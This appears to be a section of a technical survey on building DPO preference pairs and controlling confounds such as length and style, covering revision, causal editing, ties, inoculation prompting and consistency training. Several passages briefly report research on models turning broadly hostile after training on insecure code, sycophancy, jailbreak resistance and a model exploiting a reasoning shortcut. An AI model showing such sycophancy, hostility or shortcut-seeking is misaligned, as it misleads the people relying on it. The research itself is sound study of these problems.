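The most useful comparison is between the top and bottom rows. GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses in both, but only the revisions started from Llama's answer. Under DPO, revising instead of writing from scratch improved the mean result by about 5 points, and by about 7 on a later version of the test. The answers written from scratch weren't bad in themselves, since training Llama only to imitate them raised its score by up to 2.45 points. Llama got worse when DPO also contrasted them with its own answers, which suggests that it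 learned irrelevant differences between the two models' writing.

The evidence that revision beats a judge is weaker. The gain of 7.65 points is the best of 18 results on the test, and selecting results this way inflates every method's gain. On the later version of the test, CLAIR's best gain with APO-zero was 5.95 points, compared with 5.35 for judged pairs of Llama's own answers. CLAIR's poor result with DPO didn't recur on that version, where its best gain with DPO was 5.05 points. The choice of loss clearly matters, but these results don't show how much.

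CLAIR pairs are also less alike than the word "minimally" suggests. An overlap of 43% means that if each response has 100 distinct tokens, they share about 60. Two independent answers from Llama shared almost as many. In a published example, Llama miscounts the Paris restaurants on a list, and fixing the mistake requires changing a 2 to a 3. The revision makes that change, but it also adds praise for Paris as a "culinary capital" and removes Llama's closing question.

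Some of these changes follow from the instructions to write a "clearer, more correct, and more engaging" answer. A model trained on the pairs learns all three qualities together, and nobody can tell from the pairs which one made an answer better. Length also remained a confound. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues discarded revisions that changed the length too much, but models trained on the rest still wrote longer answers, by an average of 966 characters with DPO and 520 with APO-zero.

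That may have helped its score. More than half of the 7.65 points came from trivia questions, where a longer answer has more chances to mention the right name. On MMLU questions, its score fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

To isolate formality, a developer would ask the reviser only for a more formal tone. This would probably have limited success, because Chang and colleagues found that telling a model to change nothing else barely reduced side effects when it rewrote texts. Every trace of editing would also be in the chosen response. Pairing the formal version with a second rewrite that makes it informal again, as in RATE, would cancel some of these traces.

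### Adding pairs that hold one feature fixed

A developer can add new pairs that separate the confound from the quality instead of cleaning every pair. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) did this for length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. They had GPT-4o-mini edit responses from 50,000 preference pairs. Some edits kept the meaning and changed the length, for instance by adding or removing filler. Others kept the length and changed the content, for instance by replacing details. A classifier then discarded edits that didn't meet these conditions.

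Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. Kim and colleagues shorten A to B's length without changing its meaning. If the model now prefers B, they conclude that it had preferred A for its length. They count a pair as biased when more than half of such edits reverse the model's choice, which happened for 47% of pairs. They then train the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer A to an equally long version with worse content.

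The retrained reward model no longer preferred longer answers. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, the original reward model agreed with them 24.9% of the time and the retrained one 49.3%. Kim and colleagues then used each reward model to train a language model. The language model trained with the new reward model gave answers about 45% shorter than the other's, and it beat a Llama 2 model 32.6% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the other. With a statistical correction for length, the win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues warn that this correction is unreliable when a model's answers are always longer than its competitor's, so the uncorrected figures are safer.

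The retrained reward model hadn't learned much about quality, though. Its score of 49.3% is about what guessing would give, and it scored only 50.6% on RewardBench, where the original model scored 48.6%. This also casts doubt on the new labels, which rely on a reward model scoring content correctly once the lengths match. An inaccurate reward model will reverse some of its choices after any edit, whether or not it is biased towards length.

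Answers of equal length may still differ in tone or formatting, but Kim and colleagues assume that any remaining preference reflects content. The edits can also introduce a confound. In their example, GPT-4o-mini's text is on the rejected side in both new pairs, so the reward model could learn to penalize its editing. The method fails for an instruction like "be concise" because length is the intended attribute.

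### Filtering by length and sharing text

An easier way to control length is to discard pairs whose lengths differ too much. Zhu (2026), in *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, trained a small Chinese model to rewrite plain sentences in the voice of a fictional character. To make the rejected responses, Zhu removed the character's typical words and punctuation from the prompt and ran the model again. Zhu kept a pair only if the ratio of the two responses' lengths was between 0.6 and 1.5.

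This filter limits how much the lengths can differ, but not which response is longer. If every chosen response were 40% longer than the rejected one, every pair would pass and length would predict every label. A developer would also need to make the chosen response the longer one in about half the pairs.

Zhu's model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so DPO could also learn from differences in the reasoning. To prevent this, Zhu copied the reasoning from the chosen response into the rejected one. The probability of a response is the probability of its reasoning times the probability of its answer given that reasoning. When both responses have the same reasoning, its probability cancels in the DPO loss, which then depends only on the answers.

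With shared reasoning, DPO raised the style score, which counts a sentence's style only if its meaning is close enough to the original, from 0.610 to 0.632. Without sharing, the score stayed at 0.610, and the model learned to order every training pair correctly within 60 steps, apparently by finding a shortcut in the reasoning. The gain is small and comes from 150 test sentences, and the ordinary version did better for one of the eight characters. Zhu didn't test the length filter separately, so it's unclear how much it contributed.

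A developer could also give both responses the same opening or caveat, but shared text cancels exactly only at the start. A caveat at the end of both responses has a different probability after each, so it still affects the loss. This also limits minimal revision, since copied sentences no longer cancel exactly after the first change.

### Teaching the model not to care

Adding a feature only to rejected responses can overcorrect, as it did for Bharadwaj and colleagues. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, avoid this by using ties. A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in an irrelevant feature, and a coin toss decides which one to mark as chosen. If m is the gap in reward between them, the average loss for a tie is

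−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the model favours neither response (m = 0). It rises to 1.55 if the model favours either response by 3. A tie therefore pushes the model towards ignoring the feature.

Moya and colleagues trained a model on pairs in which the safer response was always the chosen one and usually had more emojis. They added ties that paired a safe response with the same response without emojis. They then tested the model on pairs in which the safer response usually had fewer emojis. The model preferred the safer response 59.3% of the time when trained with 500 random ties, and 68.4% of the time when trained with the 500 ties that had the largest reward gaps under a model trained without ties. In a hotel recommendation task, choosing ties by reward gap instead of at random raised accuracy from 74.6% to 92.1%.

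Selecting ties this way works because the model learns nothing from a tie if it is already indifferent between the responses. The rule also takes little compute, since it needs only the probabilities the model assigns to each response.

A developer could apply this to a formality dataset by adding pairs of equally formal answers, one short and one long, with random labels. However, it is hard to make the two answers equally good. Deleting emojis leaves the rest of a response intact, but removing a caveat may make it worse, and a random label would then train the model to disregard a loss of quality that matters to readers. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties for natural text. Ties also don't help with confounds that nobody has noticed, because a developer has to know which feature to vary.

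### Changing the prompt that stays in training

When training leaves out the styled prompt, as in Butcher's method, the side effects become part of the model's default behaviour too. Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this by adding an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then removing that instruction after training.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, using the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to change the model's usual language.

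The prompt has to describe the trait. Training a model on insecure code normally makes it broadly hostile as well. In another test, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code largely prevented the hostility, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not.

In another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a confound. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience was positive and all others were neutral or negative, then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the confound. Naming an unrelated feature, such as shoe size, was much less effective.

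Small changes in wording can matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy far more than the same sentence starting with "Respond". Prompts that produced more of the unwanted trait before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its inoculation prompts often failed to bring out harmful behaviour, perhaps because the model refused, and proposes small sets of added weights instead.

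If "be formal" also shortens answers, a developer could attach "keep your answers short" to both responses in each pair. But Tan et al. and Wichers et al. tested only imitation of single responses, and the explanation about surprise doesn't carry over directly to DPO. Asking for short answers makes them more likely under both the model in training and the reference model, so the effect cancels in the DPO loss. The model can still lower the loss by learning to favour short answers. Inoculation would help only if the model learned to favour them mainly when the prompt mentions length, which is possible but needs testing on preference pairs.

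The unwanted trait can also come back. Tan and colleagues found that various system prompts still brought out the hostile behaviour after training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) aims to narrow the range of prompts that do this by adding the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. Clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or prompts that deny the trait. In a formality dataset, this method would add the request for short answers only to pairs that differ in length.

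Consistency training instead tries to make the model less sensitive to irrelevant cues in the prompt. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes two versions. In one, the model answers a clean prompt and then learns to give the same answer when the prompt contains an irrelevant cue. In the other, it learns to have the same internal activations with and without the cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that matching answers protected better against jailbreaks, while matching activations had almost no effect on refusals of harmless requests.

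Before making any pairs, a developer could apply this training with placebo instructions as the irrelevant cues. If it worked, the mere presence of an instruction would no longer change the response, but asking for formality would still have side effects. The training also teaches the model to copy any faults in the clean answer, and the 2026 paper cites evidence that it can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

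### How alike should the responses be?

The simplest way to make two responses more alike is to weaken the instruction, for example to "be slightly formal". Unfortunately, this may not make the attribute any purer. Suppose the weaker instruction moves the model a fraction t of the way from the bare distribution q to the styled distribution p, so that

p_t(y) ∝ q(y)^(1−t) · p(y)^t.

The reward that training extracts is then

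log[p_t(y)/q(y)] = t · log[p(y)/q(y)] + c.

Every part of the reward shrinks by the same factor, so the side effects stay the same size relative to the intended attribute. In theory, training on these pairs at β gives the same model as training on the stronger pairs at β/t, so the developer could have raised β instead.

The labels also get noisier. In the earlier example of formality and length, when exactly one answer in a pair is formal, it is chosen 90% of the time, but this falls to 75% at t = 1/2. The corresponding figure for short answers falls from 70% to 60%, so the side effect is also harder to detect.

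Revision and matching are more promising because they reduce some differences between the responses more than others. But when two responses differ only slightly, readers may not care which they get, and a small editing mistake can make the chosen response the worse one. A label based on the prompt reflects neither problem. Training on very similar responses can also cause problems. Zhu saw the reward of the chosen responses fall during training and attributed this to their similarity to the rejected ones.

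Pairs that are too different have the opposite problem, as the safety experiments by Wang and colleagues showed. CAPS sets a lower and an upper limit on contrast. The best amount of contrast depends partly on who labels the pairs. RLCD made its responses more different because LLaMA-7B couldn't reliably judge similar ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that a developer with a strong enough judge could instead make the responses more alike than two ordinary answers would be and let the judge decide which is better.
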